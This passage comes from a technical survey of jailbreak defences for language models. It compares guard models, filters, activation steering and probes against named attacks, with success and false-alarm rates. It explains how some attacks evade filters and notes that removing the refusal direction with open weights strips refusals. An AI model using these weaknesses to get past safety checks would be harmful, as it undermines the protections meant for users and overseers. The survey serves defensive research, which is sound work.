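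Checking answers instead of prompts did cause fewer false alarms. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it checked the prompt and less than 5% when it checked the answer. A question about poisons may sound suspicious by itself but be clearly harmless once the answer turns out to be about storing cleaning products safely. This kind of guard adds delay because it has to wait for the finished answer. A filter that reads the answer as it streams can act sooner.

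### Attacks that start from known jailbreaks

The tests by Chu and colleagues explain part of this pattern. They separate attacks that start from a handwritten jailbreak, which they call a seed, from those that build a prompt without one. These are average success rates over the models on which each attack could run:

| Attack | Seed | No defence | OpenAI moderation | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
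|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Random search | Yes | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 57% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 63% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

The random-search attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix that it changes at random, keeping changes that make an agreeing reply more likely. It was the most successful attack when no defence was used, but it failed completely against Prompt Guard. A defender who knows the popular templates can train a small classifier to recognise text derived from them. PAIR and TAP use more varied prompts, which are much harder for such a classifier to recognise.

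Even all eight defences together left DrAttack with a success rate of 36%. Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded against the combination and how many got past it, but not how often it blocked harmless requests. Each additional filter can block some of those requests, so the combination's zero rates against other attacks don't show that a service could use all eight at once.

The choice of questions also affects these results. The test set covers 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies, including political campaigning and unlicensed professional advice. Models answered 42% of the questions without any jailbreak. OpenAI's moderation filter mainly covers categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, so many of these questions may fall outside its scope. Its failure here is therefore weak evidence of how it handles more plainly dangerous requests.

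### Six filters against ten attacks

Xin and colleagues examined filters on both the model's input and its output. They merged five existing test sets and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful requests. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for a tutorial on making a bomb is paired with a request for one on the history of bomb technology. They ran ten attacks on seven models, though not every attack could run on every model. GPT-4 was the judge.

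The six filters were OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3. InjecGuard is a small classifier designed to detect prompt injection with fewer false alarms. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces in a language model with those of known unsafe prompts, so it needs a model's weights and checks only prompts. OpenAI's o3 is a general reasoning model, and the researchers asked it whether a text was harmful.

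This table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo. Each cell under a filter gives the detection rate on prompts, the detection rate on answers and the pass rate.

| Attack | Success without a filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 54% | 1%, 53%, 47% | 39%, 77%, 21% | 97%, 97%, 1% |
| TAP | 66% | 61%, 16%, 38% | 69%, 40%, 21% | 97%, 70%, 1% |
| Random search | 97% | 100%, 85%, 0% | 100%, 96%, 0% | 100%, 99%, 0% |
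| DrAttack | 12% | 57%, 13%, 43% | 62%, 49%, 19% | 98%, 72%, 2% |
| DeepInception | 6% | 73%, 8%, 27% | 88%, 0%, 12% | 99%, 71%, 0% |
| Crescendo | 32% | 76%, 17%, 22% | 96%, 14%, 4% | 96%, 29%, 1% |

OpenAI's filter flagged almost none of CodeChameleon's jumbled prompts but 53% of the answers, which the model wrote in ordinary language. In attacks on GPT-4o, it flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers. The gap on GPT-4o was similar for ReNeLLM, which also nests requests in other tasks, with 29% of prompts and 57% of answers flagged. Checking answers can therefore catch attacks that a prompt check misses because it doesn't decode the request.

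CodeChameleon's 47% pass rate counts every prompt that got past the filter, whether or not the attack then succeeded. Based on the published totals, its success rate against the filtered system could be anywhere from 1% to 47%.

Crescendo has the opposite pattern, with far more detections in the conversation than in the final answer. This is partly because the detection rate counts all samples, including failed attacks. Crescendo succeeded on 32% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, so even a perfect filter would flag only about 32% of the answers, since the rest are harmless.

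Failed attacks don't account for the whole gap, however. The judge considered 32% of the answers harmful, but Llama Guard flagged only 14%, so it missed more than half of the harmful ones. On GPT-4o, it flagged 11% when the judge considered 43% harmful. OpenAI's o3 flagged 29% and 39% on the two models, close to the judge's figures. A gradual conversation may end in an answer whose harm is hard to recognise without careful reading.

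The high detection rates on Crescendo's prompts also need some caution. They are almost the same as the rates for plain harmful requests in the same study:

| Filter | Crescendo conversations with GPT-4 Turbo | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 76% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 96% |
| InjecGuard | 45% | 47% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 97% |
| o3 | 96% | 99% |

The Crescendo figures are weak evidence that text filters can handle gradual escalation. The text the filters checked most likely still contained the request in nearly plain words, since at least some filters should have done worse if Crescendo had hidden it well. Xin and colleagues used a community implementation of the attack, which may be less subtle than a human attacker. Wang and colleagues got very different results with other multi-turn attacks, where Llama Guard's prompt check let through 97% of ActorAttack's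 prompts and all of X-Teaming's.

#### Errors in the published figures

A sample passes only if the prompt check and the answer check both miss it, so the pass rate can't be higher than 1 minus the larger of the two detection rates. Some of the paper's figures break this rule. For PAIR on GPT-4o, it reports that Prompt Guard detected 99% of prompts but passed 29% of samples, when the maximum is 1%. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4 Turbo, it reports that Llama Guard flagged 92% of prompts and 90% of answers but passed 21% of samples, when the maximum is 8%. Several of the random-search figures for GPT-4o are identical to those for ReNeLLM, which suggests a copying mistake.

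All the figures in the table for GPT-4 Turbo satisfy the rule, as do those quoted for CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM and Crescendo on GPT-4o. The figures are therefore possible, but they could still contain other errors. The large differences, such as 1% against 53% for CodeChameleon, are more reliable than the small ones.

#### False alarms

Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on the 417 plain harmful requests and their harmless counterparts:

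| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flagged nearly every attack prompt in the study, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detection rates do not show that it can recognise attacks. Prompt Guard gives separate probabilities for "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", and the false alarms probably arose because the researchers added the last two together. The injection label is meant largely for content from third parties, where any command is suspicious. A user's message to a chatbot is usually a command, so the combined score may be high for almost any message.

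The other studies support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that, on Vicuna-13B, Prompt Guard let through 96% of TAP's prompts and 99% of DrAttack's. Their normalised scores imply a false positive rate of a few per cent on OR-Bench. Used that way, Prompt Guard needs little compute and detects familiar jailbreak text, but it misses most newly written jailbreak prompts.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. One of the six filters flags everything, so this was bound to be true. The results for o3 are stronger evidence, since it let through no more than 6% of the samples from any attack on the two GPT-4 models. It took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. The 14% false positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because few users make requests as close to harmful subjects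 as the harmless ones in this test.

### Comparing a prompt with its reconstruction

Guard models have trouble when an attack hides the meaning of the request. DoubtProbe, the defence proposed by Yin and colleagues, tries to use the hiding itself as a sign of an attack. It runs two checks on the prompt:

1. **Structural check.** A language model breaks the prompt into a structured summary of its parts. The model then rebuilds the request from the summary alone, without seeing the original. A comparison step looks for important content that went missing or became vaguer.
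2. **Semantic check.** A language model reads the original prompt and judges whether the request is unsafe.

The system blocks the prompt if either check fails. In the lemon cake example, the summary of a CodeChameleon prompt might describe a list of words and a program for sorting them. The reconstruction would then be a general programming exercise that doesn't mention a cake.

The paper gives a short argument that content missing from the summary can't reappear. Let f turn a prompt into its summary, and let φ be some important feature of the prompt. If two prompts have the same summary, f(Q₁) = f(Q₂), but differ in the feature, φ(Q₁) ≠ φ(Q₂), no procedure given only the summary is guaranteed to restore the feature in both. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to harmless prompts. Experiments are needed to show whether summarising removes more from attacks than from ordinary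 requests.

Yin and colleagues tested the two checks separately and together on Qwen2.5-72B. CodeAttack, like CodeChameleon, puts the request inside code.

| Attack | No defence | Structural check only | Semantic check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN role-play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

The structural check stops nearly all of the code-based attacks but almost none of the role-play attacks. The request in a DAN prompt is explicit, so its summary can be accurate and the reconstruction can match the original. The semantic check accounts for most of the protection against PAIR's fluent prompts. With both checks, the system refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious.

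The CodeAttack average also combines versions with very different success rates. A version that arranges the request as a stack, a common data structure in programming, succeeded 96.9% of the time without a defence and 0.2% of the time with DoubtProbe. Most of the other versions rarely worked on this model even without a defence.

DoubtProbe added only 5% to response times because its checks run while the main model writes the answer, but this estimate comes from ten prompts. The extra calls to a large language model still cost money. Most of the results come from prompts prepared in advance, and one search method succeeded on 22% of requests when it could adapt to the defence.

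### Newer guard models and conflicting false positive rates

The newest guard model in these comparisons is Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025. In Yin and colleagues' tests from June 2026, it reduced the success rate of the random-search attack from 83% to 5% and of PAIR from 45% to 22%, but of DAN only from 43% to 33%. Role-play and newly written prompts therefore remained a problem, although guards released in 2026 may do better. The results for o3 suggest that a guard with stronger reasoning would recognise more disguised requests, at a higher cost per check.

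False positive rates are harder to compare. Yin and colleagues report that a system with Llama Guard 3 refused 83% of the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness. Xin and colleagues, who link to the same version of Llama Guard, found a rate of only 6% on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, which should be harder to classify. Results for SmoothLLM also conflict. Yin and colleagues report a false positive rate of 95% on AlpacaEval, whereas no defence in Wang and colleagues' study exceeded 8.3% on the same instructions.

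Differences this large probably come from how the researchers set up the defences. Yin and colleagues report low attack success rates for SmoothLLM and Llama Guard 3, but these are poor evidence of protection because so many everyday instructions were also refused. Their figures for Llama Guard 4 are more plausible but still odd, because the system refused 10.3% of everyday instructions but only 0.4% of harmless requests chosen to sound suspicious. Anyone choosing a guard model would need to measure false alarms on their own users' requests, with the threshold and labels they plan to use.

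## Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs so that the model is more likely to refuse, whereas text filters and guard models leave the main model unchanged. Steering grew out of research into how models represent refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that one vector controls much of a chat model's tendency to refuse. To compute such a vector, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract the averages:

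r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as the chat format, and keeps what differs. A chat model refuses most plainly harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so r also points from answered requests towards refused ones.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 0) on harmless requests and (3, 2) on harmful ones, then r = (0, 2).

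Arditi and colleagues tested the vector in both directions. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. Subtracting an activation's component along r̂,

h' = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

at every layer and position made models answer many of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding r made models refuse harmless instructions. The subtraction is an attack open to anyone who has the weights, and the addition is the starting point for a defence.

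*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two later findings that complicate the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the instruction, from a refusal direction, measured a few tokens later. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful. A defence against such jailbreaks could detect harm along the first direction and steer the model towards refusal along the second.

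### Fixed steering

Fixed steering adds the same vector to every input, usually at one or more middle layers:

h' = h + αr

The number α sets the steering strength. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Even at a workable strength, the model refuses harmless requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a small Qwen model with an added refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro.

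To see why, suppose that a simplified model refuses whenever r̂ · h exceeds a threshold T. Fixed steering raises r̂ · h by α‖r‖ for every input, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold to T − α‖r‖. The steered model refuses more attacks and more harmless requests, but it separates the two no better than before. Real models can behave differently because their later layers respond non-linearly to the added vector.

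Choosing a different refusal direction doesn't seem to help much. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

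### CAST: steering only when a test is met

Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), adds a gate. It uses two vectors, a refusal vector v that changes the model's behaviour and a condition vector c that decides when to apply it:

1. At a chosen layer, project the activation h onto c.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between h and its projection.
3. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, add αv to the activations at the steering layers. Otherwise, change nothing.

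In this basic form, the similarity works out as

|h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

so it depends on the angle between h and c and not on their lengths. (In practice, Lee and colleagues apply a further non-linear function to the projection.) An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and which side of it triggers steering. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with little refusal training, the search chose layer 7 and steering whenever the value was below 0.048.

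To compute v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of response openings, one refusing and one agreeing. Both groups use the same instructions, so the vector mostly reflects refusal. For c, they generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and compared them with ordinary instructions. In both cases they used the main direction of variation between the two groups instead of the difference of means.

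They then tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that it had not seen:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused about seven more of the 500 harmless requests than it did without steering. Llama 3.1 8B, which had more safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. CAST can therefore bring a weakly protected model to about the level of one with more safety training.

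These are refusal rates on plain requests without a jailbreak, so they don't measure how well CAST works against any attack family. A jailbreak can affect the gate as well as the model's own refusal. Lee and colleagues computed c from activations averaged over whole prompts, and a few paragraphs of fiction or code around a request could move the activations away from those of the plain requests. More training examples may not solve this, since performance levelled off quickly as they added data.

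CAST also allows rules that a single refusal vector can't express. A company can combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech or legal advice, or reverse the test so that the model refuses everything outside one subject. The reversed test also worked on categories absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware, and it worked better for subjects that differ clearly from others. It may be the better defence for a narrow service because any jailbreak would have to make the request look like a permitted one.

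### AlphaSteer: a correction that vanishes on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, has no on-off gate. It computes a different correction for each activation:

h' = h + λΔPh

- **h** is the original activation, a vector of d numbers, and **h'** is the steered one.
- **P** is a d × d matrix that removes the part of h lying in the directions that harmless activations use. What remains is Ph.
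- **Δ** is a learned d × d matrix that turns this remainder into a push towards refusal.
- **λ** is the strength of the steering.

The method first computes P by collecting the activations of many harmless requests and finding the directions in which they have almost no component. These directions form the null space of the harmless activations, and P projects onto it. For a harmless activation h, Ph is close to zero, so the correction is too, whatever Δ is.

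Next comes Δ. If the columns of H are activations from harmful requests, and every column of R is a copy of the refusal vector, Δ minimises an expression of the form

‖ΔPH − R‖² + β‖ΔP‖²

The first term makes the correction for harmful requests resemble the refusal vector. The second keeps the matrix small, which limits overfitting to the examples. This is a regularised least-squares problem, so it can be solved directly, without retraining the model.

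In the two-number example, all harmless activations lie along the first axis, so P deletes the first number and keeps the second, giving P(3, 2) = (0, 2). This is already the refusal vector, so Δ can leave it unchanged. With λ = 1, the correction for (3, 2) is (0, 2) and the result is (3, 4). For the harmless activation (3, 0), the remainder and the correction are both zero. For (3, 0.1), the correction is only (0, 0.1).

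The next table compares the designs on the same three activations. Fixed steering uses α = 1, and CAST uses c = (0, 1) and steers when the similarity is above 0.3.

| Original activation | Fixed steering | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), harmless | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 2), harmful | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (3, 0.1), unclear | (3, 2.1) | (3, 0.1) | (3, 0.2) |

Fixed steering moves the harmless request to exactly where a harmful one was before, which illustrates over-refusal. The other two designs avoid this but have little effect on the third activation, which could belong to an unusual harmless request or to an attack disguised well enough to resemble one. Raising λ to 10 would move it to (3, 1.1), but would also move the plainly harmful activation to (3, 22), where a real model might produce nonsense. AlphaSteer therefore depends on attacks producing detectable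 changes in directions that harmless requests hardly use. That assumption may fail for CodeChameleon and similar attacks, which try to hide a request's intent.

A real model also has no exact null space. A large enough variety of harmless requests will use every direction a little, so the designer has to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as unused. Keeping more directions in P gives the defence more ways to detect attacks but disturbs harmless requests more.

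An outside test raises some doubt about how well AlphaSteer transfers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) re-implemented AlphaSteer and compared it with its own method, which decides how strongly to steer at each token. AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off between steering and general knowledge on all three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers had an interest in the result and may have tuned their own method more carefully. They also say AlphaSteer is harder to inspect in practice, because its behaviour comes from three estimation steps that are hard to interpret, while their method gives engineers one number per token to check. At d = 4,096, the size of Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer's combined matrix ΔP has almost 17 million entries for each steered layer.

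### CC-Delta: undoing the effect of the jailbreak

The side effects of steering may arise partly because a model stores many concepts in overlapping directions, so a push along one disturbs others. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these concepts. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any token, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. Researchers train SAEs mainly to interpret models.

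Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use existing SAEs for a defence called CC-Delta. Most refusal vectors come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but CC-Delta compares a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak:

1. Run the model on the plain request and on the jailbreak that contains it word for word.
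2. In both runs, take the SAE features at the tokens of the request only, and average them over those tokens.
3. Subtract the jailbreak average from the plain average.
4. Across 2,020 such pairs, keep the features that shift consistently, using a statistical test. Drop features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the templates.
5. While the model runs, shift the highest-ranked features by their average difference, δ.

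For the cake request, steps 2 and 3 would measure how a preceding role-play prompt changes the model's representation of "lemon cake". CC-Delta then reverses that change so that the model's refusal training can take effect.

In use, the defence is simpler than these steps suggest. Let z be the feature list, D the SAE's decoding matrix, b its constant term and e the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that h = Dz + b + e. If m is a list of ones and zeros marking the selected features, then

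h' = D(z + α(m ⊙ δ)) + b + e = h + αD(m ⊙ δ)

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The last term is the same for every input, so CC-Delta is a form of fixed steering. The SAE serves only to find a better vector, and the running system doesn't need it.

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They applied each of 12 fixed attacks to 404 test requests and also ran PAIR for up to 20 rounds. Two StrongREJECT judges, a prompted GPT-4o-mini and a small model trained for the task, scored the answers. The safety measure is 1 minus their average score. This differs from an attack success rate because a safety score of 0.9 could mean that one attack in ten succeeded fully, or that many got slightly harmful answers.

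The main baseline was Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a common form of fixed steering that adds a difference of mean activations. For a similar loss of usefulness, CC-Delta made all four models safer than CAA did. CC-Delta learned from only five handwritten jailbreaks, mostly role-play prompts, but also worked on the seven attacks held out from training. Five of these seven used persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, and another split the request into parts. The advantage over CAA was at least as clear against PAIR.

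Latent adversarial training, which retrains the model to resist disturbances to its activations, made three of the four models safer than CC-Delta did. But it used about twice as much training data, and its strength can't be adjusted while the model runs.

CC-Delta can't learn from a GCG suffix because the suffix comes after the request, so under causal attention the differences in step 3 would all be zero. It might still weaken such an attack, but none of the 13 attacks in the study used a gibberish suffix.

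### GSAE on GCG, AutoDAN and TAP

*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, first published December 2025) provides better evidence on search-based attacks. An ordinary SAE treats its features as independent, which may be a poor fit if refusal depends on many features working together. The paper's version, GSAE, builds a graph of which neurons tend to be active together and trains the autoencoder so that its directions vary smoothly over this graph. The defence steers with a set of these directions, and two gates control when it steers.

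Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for GSAE and several alternatives on its page *Jailbreak Attack Robustness on Jailbreak Attack Evaluation Set Llama-3 8B*. Higher scores mean better protection.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAE | 100 | 95.1 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| Steering with an ordinary SAE | 72.5 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| Safety-tuned baseline | 65.4 | 55.3 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
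| CAA | 58.1 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 46.5 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 41.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 28.0 |

Both simpler forms of steering defend best against GCG, slightly less well against AutoDAN, and least well against TAP and the adaptive attack. This is consistent with how TAP works, since it can try a new framing whenever one fails. CAA scores below the safety-tuned baseline on all four attacks, so adding a fixed vector is not obviously better than extra training. Wizwand doesn't report the judge, the number of attacks, or how the adaptive attack adapts. The difference between scores of 90 and 95 may not be real, though the one between 90 and 50 probably is.

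Wizwand's *Safety Performance on WildJailbreak* compares versions of GSAE using a selective refusal score, which rewards refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. On Llama 3 8B, the full system scores 90.1, a version with only the input gate 82.4 and one without gates 78.1. Replacing the real graph with random ones lowers the score to 60.1, and a variant that apparently uses a single direction scores 55.4. CAA scores 42.0. Most of the improvement over CAA therefore comes from the directions, with a smaller contribution from the gates. In Yeon and colleagues' own comparison, adding the graph to an otherwise unchanged system also raised the selective refusal score, by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench.

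An SAE can also hinder gradient-based attacks without any steering. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal inserted existing SAEs into models from four families, so that later layers received reconstructed activations. Success rates fell by up to a factor of five in tests that included GCG and BEAST, another attack that needs access to the model. Suffixes also transferred less well between models. The effect depended on how many features the SAE allowed to be active at once. The defence probably works because the reconstruction discards small details that an optimised suffix relies on. CC-Delta wouldn't get this benefit because it adds the reconstruction error back.

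### Which attacks the tests cover

The evidence for steering is strongest against attacks whose prompts still state the harmful request in readable language. GSAE scored well on GCG and AutoDAN, and CC-Delta improved safety against handwritten role-play. The results against PAIR and TAP are more interesting because text classifiers that look for known jailbreaks often miss these attacks. These results suggest that reworded requests still produce activations with something in common, at least in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

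There is little evidence on how well activation steering works against obfuscation. CC-Delta's test set had one attack that splits a request into parts, but none that encodes it or hides it in scrambled code. The GSAE scores by attack include no obfuscation attacks. Neither CC-Delta's tests nor the GSAE comparison included Crescendo, intent laundering or prefilling.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified SAE features that are active when a model refuses. This made the model more robust to both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, but it also lowered scores on several general benchmarks, even for safe inputs, so the protection may come partly from a general loss of ability.

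### Over-refusal, hedging and garbled answers

CC-Delta had different side effects. General knowledge, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, stayed almost unchanged on all four models even when safety improved greatly, but the ability to follow detailed instructions fell roughly in line with the safety gain. This makes sense for role-play attacks, which work only if the model obeys the instructions in the prompt, but legitimate users rely on the same ability. The combined measure of usefulness covers knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. It doesn't directly test whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the most likely side effect of fixed steering.

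Strong steering can also make a model write nonsense. A keyword judge counts nonsense as a successful attack, while a model judge usually counts it as a successful defence, and neither result shows that the model has stopped working properly. Assogba and colleagues therefore had a language model rate fluency as well. Circuit breakers, the training method that disrupts harmful output, scored close to zero for fluency on three of the four models. This is partly by design, since the fluency test used harmful requests, but a judge that rated only harmfulness would have missed it.

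Weaker steering may lead to hedging, where the model neither refuses nor gives a useful answer. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, a vague answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is scores 0.375. A keyword judge would count the same answer as a refusal if it contains an apology and as a full success otherwise. Hedged answers to harmless questions are also easy to miss in a false positive rate, because the model has not refused.

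### When steering weakens refusal

Companies also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as tone or format, and this can make jailbreaks easier. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues warned in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that activation steering compromises safety, and two 2026 studies give details.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests. A vector meant to increase "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. The study attributes the effect to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction, r̂. Adding a vector v with strength β changes the refusal component of every activation by β(r̂ · v). A negative change weakens refusal as a side effect, while a positive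 change can make jailbreaks harder.

Even vectors computed from harmless data can make a model easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models towards complying with requests or answering in JSON, a structured data format. Both kinds of steering made the models less likely to begin their answers with a refusal and moved harmful prompts closer to harmless ones in activation space. Adaptive attacks on the steered models reached success rates of up to 99%. The attackers needed only ordinary access, because the company running the model had already applied the steering.

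The second effect is a particular problem for CAST and AlphaSteer, which depend on harmful and harmless activations being different. If a company adds a formatting vector to a model with either defence, the activations may no longer match those used to set the threshold or compute P. Testing each vector separately would not reveal this, so the company has to repeat the jailbreak tests with both switched on.

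## Probes that decide when to intervene

CAST steers a model only when an input passes a test, so the defence can only be as good as the test. Many newer systems test inputs with a probe that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. The main doubt is whether a probe trained on some attacks can recognise others.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes

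p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on prompts labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), save the activations, and choose w and b to minimise

− Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ], summed over the prompts

This penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself doesn't change. In use, the system flags a prompt when p exceeds a threshold τ.

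For the two-number activations from the steering example, a probe with w = (0, 4) and b = −4 gives the harmless activation (3, 0) a 1.8% probability of being harmful and the harmful one (3, 2) a 98.2% probability. The unclear activation (3, 0.1) gets 2.7%, so a threshold low enough to flag it would come close to flagging harmless requests too.

Probes usually read the last tokens of the prompt, because causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Prefilled text comes after these positions, so these probes do not read it. The best layer is less clear. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rose slightly with depth. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) compared 15 places within each layer and got the best results from individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. Its defence averages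 the probabilities from the 16 heads that do best on validation data, most of them in the middle layers.

The threshold for intervening depends on which mistakes matter most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, while the false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions counted less than half as much.

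### What a gate can and can't do

A probe used as a gate switches on a further defence when its reading is positive, such as refusing the request, steering the model or running a check that takes more compute. AISA sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Below 0.4 it changes nothing, and above 0.85 it forces a stock refusal. In between, it makes the words of that refusal increasingly likely as the score rises.

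Setting the lower threshold involves the usual trade-off between reducing harmful answers and avoiding unnecessary refusals. With Llama 3.1 8B, cutting it from 0.4 to 0.15 reduced the average harmfulness of answers from 1.30 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, but refusals on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 14 to 47.

If a gate flags a share d of attacks and a second step stops a share s of those, together they stop d × s of all attacks. With d = 80%, even a perfect second step leaves one attack in five to the model's own refusal training, because it never runs on those attacks. Lowering the gate's threshold would raise d, but it would also send more harmless requests to the second step.

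When attacks are rare, those harmless requests can far outnumber them. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. If the system refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 105 harmless ones for each attack it stopped. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

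Using a guard model as the second step is more practical. If the guard model had the same error rates as the probe and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, and the guard model would run on only about 1% of traffic. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because both may wrongly flag a harmless question about malware.

Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this design with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Attacks that score below the lower threshold still get through because they never reach Flash.

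### Predicting success for unfamiliar attacks

Kirch and colleagues tested transfer directly. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a model judge decided which attempts had succeeded. They then trained three kinds of probes to predict success from the final prompt token: linear probes, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and a small transformer.

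When the test attempts came from the same attack methods as the training data, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, left out one at a time, and tested each new probe on the missing attack. The average accuracies were much lower:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Transformer |
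|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

More complex probes didn't solve the transfer problem. Ministral is an exception, with higher accuracy, but it had little safety training and some attacks worked on it more than 90% of the time. A probe that predicted success for every attempt would score well on those attacks, so the higher accuracy may not mean the probes transferred better.

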